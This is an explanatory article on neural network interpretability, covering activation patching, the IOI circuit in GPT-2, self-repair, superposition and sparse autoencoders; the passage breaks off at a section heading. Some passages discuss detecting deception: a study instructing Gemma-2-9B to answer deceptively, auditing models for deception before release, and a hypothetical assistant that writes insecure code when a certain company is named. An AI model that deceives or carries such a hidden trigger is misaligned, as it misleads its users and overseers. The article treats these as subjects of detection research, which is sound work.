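# Causal attribution and concept geometry in neural network interpretability

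## How a network's inside can be measured and changed

Causal attribution and concept geometry are two branches of interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, its weights, which a training procedure adjusts using examples. Nobody writes the resulting rules, and people cannot work them out by looking at the weights. Causal attribution identifies which internal parts of a network produce a given behaviour and how much each part contributes. Concept geometry studies how a network's internal values are arranged, such as whether the values for sentences about women always differ in the same way from those for matching sentences about men. Most of this research concerns language models, which predict the next piece of a text. Both branches rely on recording a network's internal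 values during a run and overwriting some of them to see what changes.

### A prompt on its way through a transformer

In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) used the prompt "The nurse said that" to study gender bias in GPT-2, a family of transformer language models from 2019. The transformer is the design behind most current language models.

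A transformer handles text in tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. Here there are four, one per word. A lookup table gives each token a starting vector, which is a list of numbers, always of the same length. From then on, each position in the text has one running vector, called the residual stream, which every layer takes as input and adds to.

GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with two stages. The attention stage moves information between positions using 12 attention heads that run in parallel, so the model has 144 heads in all. At the position of "that", a head computes a query vector $q$ from the residual stream there, and a key vector $k$ for that position and each earlier one. The products $q \cdot k$, rescaled so that they are positive and sum to one, are the head's attention weights. The head uses these weights to average another set of vectors, the values, and adds a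 transformed copy of the result to the stream at "that". If most of the weight falls on "nurse", information about the nurse reaches the position where the model has to predict the next word.

The second stage, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, treats each position separately. It computes

$$W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2,$$

where $h$ is the vector at that position, $W_1$ stretches it into a much longer list, $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function applied to each entry on its own, and $W_2$ brings the list back to the original length. The entries of the long list are the MLP's neurons.

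Because both stages add to the stream and never replace it, the vector after layer $\ell$ is a plain sum. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write it (leaving out a rescaling step) as

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right),$$

with $h_0$ the starting vector. This makes it possible to ask what any one head contributed. It doesn't make the answer easy, since what a head in layer 9 adds depends on everything that layers 1 to 8 added before it.

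After the last layer, a matrix turns the vector at "that" into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A standard formula, the softmax, converts the logits into probabilities. In Vig and colleagues' example, "she" gets 22.4% and "he" 3.1%. The softmax divides every token's term by the same total, so the difference between two logits equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. For "he" minus "she" that is $\ln(3.1/22.4)$, or about −2.0. Replacing "nurse" with "man" changes the probabilities to 31.5% for "he" and 2.4% for "she", a logit difference of about +2.6. Swapping one word therefore raises the logit difference by roughly 4.6, and some set of heads and neurons carried that change from the second position to the last.

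### Activations as points in a space

An activation is the list of numbers at one layer for one input and one position. In current models this list has thousands of entries, which specify a point in a space of thousands of dimensions, just as two numbers specify a point on a map. The model produces one such point per layer for every word it processes.

The distance between two activations in this space is the square root of the summed squared differences between their coordinates. It combines every kind of difference, so two activations can be far apart because of topic, grammar, position in the sentence or anything else the layer represents. The angle between two vectors, usually given as its cosine, depends only on their directions. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in absolute value, so nearly all pairs are close to perpendicular,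 and a cosine of 0.1, though small, is well above chance.

Most of the research depends on the notion of a direction. If $w$ is a vector of length one, $w^\top h$ measures how far an activation $h$ lies along $w$, and $h + \alpha w$ is $h$ moved a distance $\alpha$ in that direction. If moving from "he" sentences to "she" sentences always shifts activations along the same $w$, then $w$ may be how the model represents gender. Barez and colleagues call the general version of this idea the linear representation hypothesis and treat it as a useful approximation with known counterexamples.

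Individual coordinates of the residual stream need not mean anything, because no operation there singles out one axis over another. Rotating the whole space, and the neighbouring weights to match, would leave the outputs unchanged. By contrast, $\sigma$ acts on each MLP neuron separately, which gives researchers some reason to look for meaning in individual neurons.

### Presence, use and explanation

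Suppose a researcher records GPT-2's activations at "nurse", "doctor", "receptionist" and so on, and finds that a simple classifier, called a probe, can tell from them whether people associate the profession with women. This shows that the association is present in the activations. It doesn't show whether the model uses the association when it predicts a pronoun, or whether the association explains this output, the 22.4% for "she" after this prompt. David Bau, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told the interviewer Yascha Mounk in *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks* that much of the subject comes down to two questions: "what does it know, and what does it use?"

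A probe's success is a correlation between activations and labels, which can show that information is present but not that the network uses it. The residual stream at "nurse" starts from a vector specific to that word, so a classifier could very likely recover many facts about nurses from it, including facts with no bearing on pronouns. Barez and colleagues add that later layers may never access what a probe finds, and that the probe may have detected something that only correlates with the property, such as how common a word is.

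Experiments show that a probe's success at reading a property from a network's activations does not establish that the network uses that property. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), some training tasks required a linguistic property, such as the tense of a verb, and others did not, but probes did about equally well in both cases. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues deleted properties such as part of speech from the activations of BERT, an older language model, and measured the effect on its word predictions. How well a probe could read a property did not correlate with how much deleting it changed the predictions. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), when a model had picked the wrong candidate out of about fifty, a probe on its final layer still recovered the right one 73.9% of the time.

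The gap also appears during training. *Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) tested each of six sizes of Pythia, a set of open models with saved training checkpoints, at eight points in training. A probe could read the target variable almost perfectly from the earliest checkpoint on, but pushing the activations along the probe's direction had no clear effect on the answer in 43 of the 48 combinations of size and checkpoint. The result is suggestive at best. The push was a single vector at a single layer, which Xun concedes is the weakest form of the method. The variable was also readable after only 1,000 training steps, when the largest model's answers were barely better than chance, so the wording of the prompt may give it away.

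Presence can still be useful. A monitor that only has to raise an alarm can work from a correlate, as Barez and colleagues point out, as long as the correlation holds where the monitor is deployed.

Use is hard to define, partly because a network always uses information for some particular task. The philosopher Jacqueline Harding has proposed that a pattern of activations represents a property only if the system uses the information in it to perform the task. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that this ties every claim about representation to one task, so the claim no longer carries over to others. The restriction seems right for causal attribution, whether or not it is right as a theory of representation. GPT-2 might well use the gender association of "nurse" to predict a pronoun but ignore it when predicting a verb.

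The step from use to explanation is where claims most often overreach. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, told Gemma-2-9B, a model that Google released in 2024, to answer deceptively when asked whether factual statements were true. They split the model's activations into 16,384 learned features and ranked these twice, by how closely each lines up with a truth probe and by how strongly the model's True-or-False score responds to it. The top 200 of the two lists had only 22 features in common. Removing features that were high on both lists flipped between 13% and 27% of the answers, depending on how many went. Sets of the same size that only the probe favoured flipped about 6%, and random sets 1%. So the model uses the shared features. (The contrast is weaker than those figures suggest, since on statements held back from the ranking it was 12% against 8.5%,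 and even the probe's own favourites beat random features easily.)

Removing the 54 features changed 27% of the model's answers and left the other 73% as they were. For a statement whose answer didn't change, the experiment doesn't show that the model answered False because of these features. It doesn't rule this out either, because other parts of the network may have compensated for the loss. Explaining a single output requires an experiment on that output and a measure of how much of it the proposed cause accounts for.

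### Intervention

The idea of causation behind these experiments comes largely from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. His causal models are graphs in which each variable is computed from the variables that point to it. Intervening on a variable, written $do(z = v)$, means disconnecting it from its usual inputs, fixing it at $v$, and computing everything downstream by the same rules as before.

Setting $z$ to $v$ differs from observing that $z$ equals $v$. For example, a neuron might be high at "nurse" and low at "doctor", and "she" might be likelier across many sentences when the neuron is high. This correlation is not evidence that the neuron affects the pronoun, because the profession word drives the neuron and could also drive the pronoun by another route. Forcing the neuron low while leaving "nurse" in the prompt separates the two possibilities. If the probability of "she" stays at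 22.4%, the correlation came from the word, or another part of the network compensated, which can happen with any removal.

Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, describe the whole field in these terms. A network's computation already is a causal graph, with the input at one end, the output at the other and every internal part a mediator in between. For an output measure $m$ and a mediator whose normal value on input $x$ is $z_1$, they define its indirect effect as

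$$\text{IE} = m(x \mid z = z_1) - m(x \mid do(z = z_2)),$$

the change in the output when the mediator takes some other value $z_2$ and nothing else is touched by hand.

Medicine cannot measure a drug's effect on one person, because the patient either takes the drug or doesn't, and the outcome of the other choice stays unknown. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. Trials get around it by averaging over many patients. Vig and colleagues point out that networks don't have this problem, because one can run the same prompt through the same weights with and without a change and see both outcomes. Brains are even harder to study than patients in a drug trial, because neuroscientists can barely take the readings. Bau says that recording from a handful of neurons in a mouse can take five years, while a computer scientist can look at billions of signals in a network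 within minutes. A line of code can set one of those signals to an exact value and undo the change afterwards.

Deciding what to change is still hard. A layer with $n$ neurons has $2^n$ subsets of neurons to choose from, as well as directions that don't align with any single neuron. The replacement value also matters, because an activation that no real text would produce can cause behaviour the network never shows in normal operation.

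### Two lines of work

Concept geometry grew out of word vectors. In *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013) trained small networks to predict a word from its neighbours, or the neighbours from the word, and kept the vector learned for each word. Earlier work had found that the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", is closest to "queen". Mikolov and colleagues built a test of 19,544 questions of this kind, such as which word relates to "small" as "biggest" relates to "big". With 640-dimensional vectors, their Skip-gram model got 55% of the questions about meaning and 59% of those about grammar exactly right, compared with 9% and 36% for an older recurrent network. *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (2013) contains a similar example with capitals, in which the vector for "Madrid",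 minus "Spain", plus "France", is closest to "Paris".

These results made it plausible that a relation between concepts could be represented as a direction. They are weaker than "king − man + woman = queen" suggests, because the search for the nearest word excludes the words in the question, so "queen" only has to be closer than everything except "king", "man" and "woman". The analogy test also never changes a vector inside a running model to see whether the model's prediction changes accordingly. Finally, a word vector is the same in every sentence, while a transformer's activation at "nurse" changes with the layer and the words before it.

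Causal attribution in language models took its present form with Vig and colleagues, though a few earlier researchers had already altered a network's internal values. Vig and colleagues measure gender bias as the probability of "he" divided by that of "she", which is about 0.14 when the prompt contains "nurse" and 13.1 when it contains "man". The total effect of replacing "nurse" with "man" is the relative change in this ratio, $13.1/0.14 - 1$, or about 92.6. They split this into indirect and direct effects. A neuron's indirect effect is the relative change when the prompt still reads "nurse" but the neuron takes the value it would have had with "man". The direct effect is the relative change when the prompt reads "man" but the neuron is held at its "nurse" value.

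The attention-head experiments used longer sentences, such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", and compared stereotypical with anti-stereotypical continuations. In GPT-2 small, changing 10 of the 144 heads matched the effect of changing all of them, and the first six heads the search picked were in layers 4 and 5. A copy of the model with random weights showed no such concentration. GPT-2 is tiny by today's standards and the behaviour was chosen to be simple, so the count of ten may not hold for larger models. Researchers still use the method of swapping in a value from another input.

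Causal attribution can show that a head in layer 5 matters without showing what information it carries. Work on concept geometry can find a direction that represents gender, but this doesn't establish whether the model's output depends on that direction. Much current work combines the two approaches by treating the direction itself as the causal mediator. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure in the activations that both predicts a concept and has a causal influence on it.

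Someone checking a model for deception before its release needs a measurement from concept geometry that tracks deception itself and not something correlated with it. They also need causal attribution to show that whatever is being measured drives the model's behaviour. Both findings need to hold on untested inputs, and the check needs an accurate estimate of how much of the behaviour neither explains.

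## Setting up a comparison that isolates a cause

To attribute a behaviour to part of a network, a researcher needs two runs that differ in one chosen respect and a number that measures the difference. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) built such comparisons to study how GPT-2 small performs a grammatical task they called indirect object identification (IOI). In the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", for example, the correct next word is "Mary", the name that isn't the subject of the second clause. Later researchers have used the same task to study how experimental choices affect the results.

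### One measurement, step by step

The researcher first expresses the behaviour as a number. For this prompt, that number is usually the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Over 100,000 IOI prompts, Wang and colleagues measured an average logit difference of 3.56 in GPT-2 small, and the correct name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

The next step is to alter the prompt so that the behaviour changes. Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" gives "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", and the correct next word is now "John". The two prompts have the same grammar and their tokens line up position by position, so each activation in one run has a clear counterpart in the other.

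Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the three runs that follow. The first is on the original prompt and saves the output of the component under study, say one attention head. The second, on the altered prompt, gives the broken baseline. The third is also on the altered prompt, but with the head's output overwritten by the saved one, and all later layers compute from there. This is activation patching. (Geiger, in *The Emerging Causal Paradigm in Mechanistic Interpretability*, uses the name interchange intervention for the same swap when it tests whether a network implements a given algorithm.)

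Suppose the logit difference is 4.0 on the original prompt, −1.0 on the altered one and 2.5 after restoring the head. The head then recovers

$$\frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{altered}}}{LD_{\text{original}} - LD_{\text{altered}}} = \frac{2.5 + 1.0}{4.0 + 1.0} = 70\%$$

of the effect. Dividing by the gap between the two prompts puts different pairs on one scale, where 0 means that the patch did nothing and 1 that it restored the original behaviour in full. Values outside this range do occur, and a head that works against the right answer gets a negative score. A pair whose two prompts have nearly equal logit differences puts a number near zero in the denominator and can produce almost any percentage, so it is better to leave such pairs out.

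The 70% measures how far restoring this head alone moves the altered run back towards the original. Another head might recover 60% on the same pair, because the effects of separate patches need not sum to 100%. In practice, researchers repeat the measurement for every head and average over many prompts (500 in Zhang and Nanda's IOI experiments).

### Total, direct and indirect effects

A head can raise the logit of "Mary" in two ways. The vector it adds to the residual stream may point in a direction that the final matrix converts into a higher score for "Mary", or later heads and MLPs may read that vector and change what they add themselves. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, separate the two using Pearl's notation. Let $Y(x)$ be the output measure on prompt $x$, $z$ the head's normal output and $z'$ its replacement. Let $m$ stand for the values of all other components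 in the normal run, and $m'$ for their values once the head has been replaced. Then

$$\text{TE} = Y(x \mid do(Z = z')) - Y(x)$$
$$\text{DE} = Y(x \mid do(Z = z', M = m)) - Y(x)$$
$$\text{IE} = Y(x \mid do(Z = z, M = m')) - Y(x)$$

The researcher measures the total effect by replacing the head's output and letting everything downstream respond. They measure the direct effect by replacing the output but holding everything else at its normal value. They measure the indirect effect by leaving the head's output unchanged and giving the other components the values they would have taken after the replacement.

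Two papers that both report "indirect effects" may have measured different things. What Mueller and colleagues call a mediator's indirect effect is what McGrath and colleagues call its total effect, with the sign reversed. The terms differ because Mueller and colleagues trace effects from the prompt, so any influence that passes through a head is indirect, whereas McGrath and colleagues start from the head.

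The final logits are a linear function of the residual stream, apart from a rescaling step, and the stream is a sum. If the rescaling is held fixed, the direct and indirect effects of a head at the last position therefore add up to its total effect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) gives an example in which a head contributes 0.5 to the right answer's logit, but removing the head lowers that logit by only 0.2. The direct effect of removal is about −0.5, so later components must have added back about 0.3.

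### The circuit in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits. They replaced activations with ones from prompts containing three unrelated names, and first looked for heads with a large direct effect on the logit difference. Three heads in layers 9 and 10 stood out. These heads, which Wang and colleagues called name movers, put an average attention weight of 0.59 on the right name at the last position and raise the logit of whichever name they attend to.

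Wang and colleagues next looked for what makes the name movers favour "Mary". Four heads in layers 7 and 8, called S-inhibition heads (S for subject), change the name movers' query vectors so that they attend less to "John". The S-inhibition heads depend on heads active at the second "John", which detect that the name has occurred before. The complete circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. In effect, it finds the name that occurs twice, suppresses it and outputs the other. Two of the heads, the negative name movers, lower the logit of the correct name. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong.

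Replacing the output of every head outside the circuit with its average output lowered the logit difference by 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance. If GPT-2 relies on repetition, as this explanation implies, repeating the right name as well should confuse it. With an extra sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the two clauses, the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% on ordinary IOI prompts and 0.4% when the extra sentence repeated "John" instead. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of these prompts without knowing the circuit.

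The account is incomplete in two ways. The experiments left all the MLPs in place, although the model can't do the task without the MLPs after the first layer. Also, removing certain sets of heads hurts the circuit much more or much less than it hurts the whole model. A search for such sets found gaps of up to 3.09 in logit difference, nearly as large as the whole model's logit difference on the task.

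### What the two prompts have in common

Activation patching can only locate what differs between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching from an Italian version of the prompt locates where the model represents the language. Patching from "The Louvre is in" locates where it processes the landmark, but misses components that only represent that the answer should be a place.

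For the IOI prompt "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", they list several alterations, each of which isolates something else:

| Names in the altered prompt | What happens to the answer | What patching can locate |
|---|---|---|
| John, Mary, Mary | "John" instead of "Mary", and the first name instead of the second | the answer's identity and position, mixed together |
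| Mary, John, Mary | "John" instead of "Mary", still the second name | the answer's identity |
| John, Mary, Alice | no name occurs twice | detection of the repetition |
| Alice, Bob, Charlie | no name occurs twice, and all names are new | all components relevant to the task |

The pair in the worked example above has the fault in the first row. It changes both which name is right and where that name appears, so a head that recovers 70% could be carrying either piece of information. In GPT-2, Wang and colleagues patched the heads that detect the repetition, using prompts with another repeated name in the same place, and got less than 8% of the drop they had seen from patching the S-inhibition heads. When they changed the position information instead, they got at least 88% of that drop. These heads mostly pass on the location of the repeated name.

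The choice of pair can also cause patching to miss important heads. When Zhang and Nanda altered only the second mention of the subject, patching with the logit difference detected one of the three name movers. When they altered the first mention and the indirect object, almost every technique they tried found all three. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend exploring with small differences between prompts, which narrow down what each component tracks, and confirming a finished hypothesis on a wide range of prompts.

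### Choosing the metric

The main alternatives to the logit difference are the probability of the right answer and the KL divergence. The latter compares the whole output distribution $P$ of the original run with the distribution $Q$ of another run,

$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_t P(t) \ln \frac{P(t)}{Q(t)},$$

where $t$ runs over all tokens.

Probability is the easiest of these to understand, but equal changes in the logits don't produce equal changes in probability. If only two names were possible, raising the logit difference from 0 to 2 would raise the right name's probability from 50% to 88%, while raising it from 4 to 6 would raise the probability from 98.2% to 99.8%. Probability also can't fall below zero, so it is poor at detecting components that work against the right answer. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean. In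 one of their IOI experiments, the altered prompt had already lowered the right name's average probability to 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. The threshold for detection was a drop of 0.027, and one of the negative name movers went undetected because it caused a drop of only 0.022. They did detect it on the same prompts with the logit difference and with the KL divergence.

The logit difference is also useful because it cancels anything that raises both names equally, such as a head that promotes names in general. But it ignores every other token, so a patch that made "the" the top prediction but kept the gap between the names would look harmless. The 99.3% success rate also ignores other tokens. On the same prompts, the right name's average probability was only 49%, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for GPT-2 small on IOI,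 perhaps because there the right name had to beat every other token. The KL divergence covers the whole distribution, but it also picks up changes unrelated to the names.

A finding that depends on the metric deserves suspicion. Zhang and Nanda tested GPT-2 XL on facts such as the city of the Eiffel Tower, restoring MLP outputs at different words. The effects at the subject's last token were 4.33 times those at its middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times when measured by logit difference. The claim that the model retrieves facts mainly at the subject's last token is therefore much weaker than the first figure suggests. Logit difference seems to be the best default metric for a choice between two answers, with KL divergence as a check for side effects.

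### Choosing the replacement value

Ablating, or removing, a component means replacing its output with another value. The simplest replacement is zero, but zero is an arbitrary value, and later layers may rely on the component's usual average output. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results.

Wang and colleagues used mean ablation, which removes whatever varies across a reference set of prompts and keeps whatever is constant. The reference set therefore determines what gets removed. An average over ordinary IOI prompts would have kept the information that one name occurs twice, which is what the circuit detects, so they averaged over prompts with three different names. They did this separately for each of their 15 sentence templates to keep the grammar intact. However, an average of real activations may be one that no text produces, just as the average of points spread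 around a circle lies inside the circle.

Resampling takes the replacement value from one actual run on another prompt. The value is realistic by itself but may not fit the rest of the run. The result also depends on which prompt the researcher draws, so McGrath and colleagues used 15 draws per prompt. If a suitable reference set exists, resampling from it with enough draws seems the best option.

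When an intervention creates activations unlike any that occur in normal use, the effects can show up in how other parts of the model behave. An older way to alter a prompt is to add random noise to the starting vectors of the key words. Zhang and Nanda compared this with swapping in another name. On original prompts, the name movers put an average attention weight of 0.58 on the right name. After a swap they kept the same pattern with the two names' roles reversed, but after noise they split their attention, with 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other. Restoring the S-inhibition heads then recovered the whole effect in the swapped prompts and about half of it in the noisy ones. Noise also gave a negative score to a first-layer head, although Wang and colleagues had found evidence that this head helps with the task. So the noise removed the information about names but also disrupted the mechanism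 that the experiment was meant to study.

### Restoring and removing

Restoring a component in a broken run tests whether it is sufficient to bring the behaviour back, while removing it from a working run tests whether it is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two tests can give different results, and illustrate this with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron raises the logit of "Prize" if both words are present. Removing either the head or the neuron breaks the behaviour. But if the broken run uses a prompt of two random words, restoring the head alone does not bring the behaviour back, because "Peace" is still missing.

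An activation can carry the relevant information even if restoring it alone leaves the output unchanged. In the Nobel example, the head carries this information but needs another component to affect the output. *PatchLens (2026)*, a guide to these techniques for non-experts, is therefore wrong to state that an unchanged output means the relevant information was elsewhere.

Restoring the neuron brings back "Prize" because its saved value already reflects the head's output. So a late component can look sufficient by itself when much of the computation happened earlier.

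The situation reverses when either of two heads can do the job alone. Restoring either one recovers the behavior, but removing only one changes nothing because the other remains. A researcher who only removes components one at a time would conclude that neither head matters. Running both experiments guards against this error and the earlier one, and removing suspected substitutes together also guards against this one.

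### Self-repair

GPT-2 has substitutes of this kind. To check whether they had missed any name movers, Wang and colleagues removed all three known ones at once, and the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads had increased their direct effect on the logits, and Wang and colleagues called the eight strongest backup name movers. They suspected that the cause was dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network and so encourages redundancy.

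McGrath and colleagues found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, which was trained without dropout. So the behaviour doesn't require dropout, though dropout may still have contributed to it in GPT-2. The researchers removed whole attention layers while the model completed 1,209 factual statements, and a later attention layer often increased its contribution. They called this the hydra effect. When they removed a middle layer, later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit.

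Substitute heads account for only part of that figure. Some later MLPs normally lower the logit of the leading answer, and they lower it less when the attention layer that promoted the answer is removed. Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the logit and this causes later neurons to subtract 0.35. Removing the head removes both effects, so the logit drops by 0.15. No component has replaced the head, and 0.15 is a better measure of its net contribution than 0.5 because it includes the later subtraction.

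Rushing and Nanda looked at single heads in several model families on ordinary text. Self-repair was common in later layers but partial and erratic. For some heads, how much they contributed to a token's logit said little about how much removing them changed it, and sometimes removal improved the prediction. They also found a cause that involves no other head or neuron. Before the final matrix, a step called LayerNorm divides the residual stream by a factor $S$ proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the factor drops to a smaller value $S'$ and everything else in the stream counts for more:

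$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}.$$

If the correct answer has a logit of 15, a head has a direct effect of 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02, then the first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit drops by 0.21 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that LayerNorm makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they consider the figure rough. Some self-repair is therefore a by-product of the intervention. Holding $S$ fixed during the ablation removes this part, and avoiding zero ablation reduces it, because zeros tend to change the stream's length most.

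Self-repair does limited damage when the goal is to find circuits, because a few heads usually matter far more than the rest, and a head with a large effect will still stand out if its measured effect shrinks to 30% of its original size. Self-repair does more harm to exact percentages and to the results for borderline heads. It also means that a head's importance can reasonably be measured in two ways, by its contribution in the normal run or by the difference that removing it makes. Someone who wants to switch off a behaviour needs the second measure.

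*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what successive layers add to the residual stream in ordinary runs, without any ablation. In five of seven open model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer's contribution tended to point partly against the previous one's, with an average cosine of about −0.2. Doubling a layer's contribution made the next layer oppose it more strongly. Removing it often turned the opposition into support, though Patrawala, Feng and colleagues caution that this may be a separate mechanism. GPT-2 was one of the two families without the pattern. A direct effect measured on a single layer may therefore be more misleading in newer models than the IOI experiments on GPT-2 suggest, because it can include content that the next layer is about to cancel.

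## Choosing the parts to which behaviour is attributed

Wang and colleagues used attention heads to explain how GPT-2 predicts names. They could instead have patched single neurons or swapped words in the prompt, each of which would have answered a different question. Suppose an auditor finds that a coding assistant writes insecure code whenever a prompt mentions a certain company. Attributing this behaviour to the company's name identifies the trigger, while attributing it to particular weights might show the developer what to remove.

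| Unit | What a finding would tell the auditor | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Input tokens | which words trigger the insecure code | one run per replaced word and no access to the inside, but nothing about the mechanism |
| Steps of written reasoning | which sentence the code depends on | many fresh continuations per step; misses whatever the model leaves unwritten |
| Attention heads | which earlier words the model drew on, and where | one patched run per head; what the head passes on still needs interpreting |
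| MLP neurons | which individual values drive the code | no extra training, but a large model has millions of neurons to describe |
| Learned features | which concepts, in roughly readable form, drive the code | training a second network, which leaves part of each activation unexplained |
| Subspaces (sets of directions) | whether one chosen concept, such as the company's identity, affects the code | contrasting examples, and a guess in advance about which concept matters |
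| Weights | which part of what the model learned produces the fault on any input | an expensive search, so far tried mainly on small networks |

### Words and reasoning steps

Attribution to input tokens takes the least compute, and it works on models whose weights are secret. It fails when several words carry the same information. If the prompt names the company twice, replacing one mention may change nothing, for the same reason that removing an attention head changes nothing when another head can replace it.

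Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, so the steps of that reasoning can also serve as units. AttriCoT (2026) is a method for attributing answers to these steps. The basic experiment is to remove a step and see how the answer changes, which depends on whether the later steps are kept or rewritten. Suppose a model writes insecure code 80% of the time after ten steps of reasoning, the third of which reads "this client is low priority". Deleting step 3 and keeping the other steps might lower the rate only to 75%, because step 5 repeats the point. Deleting step 3 and letting the model rewrite everything after it might lower the rate to 20%. These two drops are the direct and total effects from the previous section. The total effect takes more computation to measure because the model has to generate new continuations. With 100 continuations per step, a rate near 20%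 has a standard error of 4 percentage points, and testing all ten steps takes 1,000 continuations.

Reasoning steps are useful because the auditor can read them. But if a step affects the answer, this shows only that the model's later text depends on it. The step may still poorly describe the computation that produced the code. And if the company's name affects the code without appearing in the reasoning, no step will be identified as the cause.

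### Superposition

Each neuron outputs a single number and can be identified without training anything, so neurons seem like natural small units for attribution. Researchers largely gave up on them because many seemed polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions.

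For example, take a layer with two dimensions and three features, each either absent or present. The best the layer can do is to space their directions 120 degrees apart:

$$v_1 = (1,\,0), \qquad v_2 = (-0.5,\,0.87), \qquad v_3 = (-0.5,\,-0.87).$$

The activation $h$ is the sum of the directions of the features present, and later layers read feature $i$ by computing $v_i \cdot h$. Any two feature directions have a dot product of −0.5, so each feature interferes with the readings of the other two.

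| Features present | Activation | Readings | Readings with negatives set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

Setting negative readings to zero, as many networks do, removes the interference when only one feature is present. With two features present, both are read at half strength, and with three, all three readings are zero. How well this works depends on how rare the features are. If each is present 1% of the time, independently of the others, then two or more occur together in only 1% of the cases where any occurs. If each is present half the time, that figure is 57%. Any two features also interfere much less in a large space. In 4,096 dimensions, where random directions have cosines of about 0.016, a hundred other active features would together shift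 a reading by roughly 0.16.

The second coordinate in the example is 0.87 for feature 2 and −0.87 for feature 3, so a neuron on that axis would respond to both. But polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition. Two features with directions (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71) are at right angles and don't interfere, yet both coordinates respond to both features. According to the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), nobody has measured how much superposition and this kind of misalignment with the axes each contribute to polysemanticity in a trained model. Barez and colleagues regard superposition in large language models as unproven.

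*Sparse Transformer* (2026) tests whether the necessary compression is possible with features learned from real text. The researchers took an MLP with 8,192 neurons, of which only a few are active at a time, and trained an ordinary MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate it. The small MLP reproduced the large one's outputs with a normalised squared error of 0.078, so an MLP can approximate a much wider, sparser one with an eighth of the neurons. But the experiment forced this compression, so it doesn't establish that ordinary training produces it.

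### Sparse autoencoders

If superposition is real, the units worth attributing behaviour to are the hidden directions, and researchers need a way to find them. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used a sparse autoencoder to extract thousands of features from a transformer with one layer. This is a small network with two parts. The encoder turns an activation $h$ into a long list of feature strengths $f$, and the decoder rebuilds the activation from them:

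$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat{h} = W_d f + b_d,$$

where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each column of $W_d$ is one feature's direction, held at length one, and there are many more columns than the activation has dimensions. Training minimises

$$\|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i.$$

The first term of the autoencoder's training loss, the reconstruction loss, penalises differences between the original activation and its reconstruction. The second term adds a sparsity penalty proportional to total feature strength, so the autoencoder learns to rebuild each activation from a few features.

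This penalty also makes features come out too weak. If an activation contains one feature at strength $a$, the total loss is lowest when the autoencoder gives it strength $a - \lambda/2$. Another common rule keeps the $k$ largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. This avoids the shrinkage but uses the same number of features for a comma as for a complicated legal term.

Whatever the rule, the copy is imperfect, and

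$$h = \hat{h} + \varepsilon,$$

where the error term $\varepsilon$ holds everything the features missed. The triangle example shows how this arises. Suppose the decoder has the three directions above and the encoder uses the same dot products. When features 1 and 2 are both present, the strengths come out as 0.5 and 0.5, the reconstruction is (0.25, 0.43), and half of the activation ends up in $\varepsilon$. Strengths of 1 and 1 would rebuild it exactly, but no encoder of this form gets both the one-feature and the two-feature cases right.

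Anyone attributing behaviour to features has to patch the reconstruction error $\varepsilon$ as a separate component. Otherwise the attribution explains the behaviour of the reconstruction, which may differ from that of the real model. The error could matter most in audits, because a dictionary trained on ordinary text may have no feature for a rare concept.

### Faults of learned features

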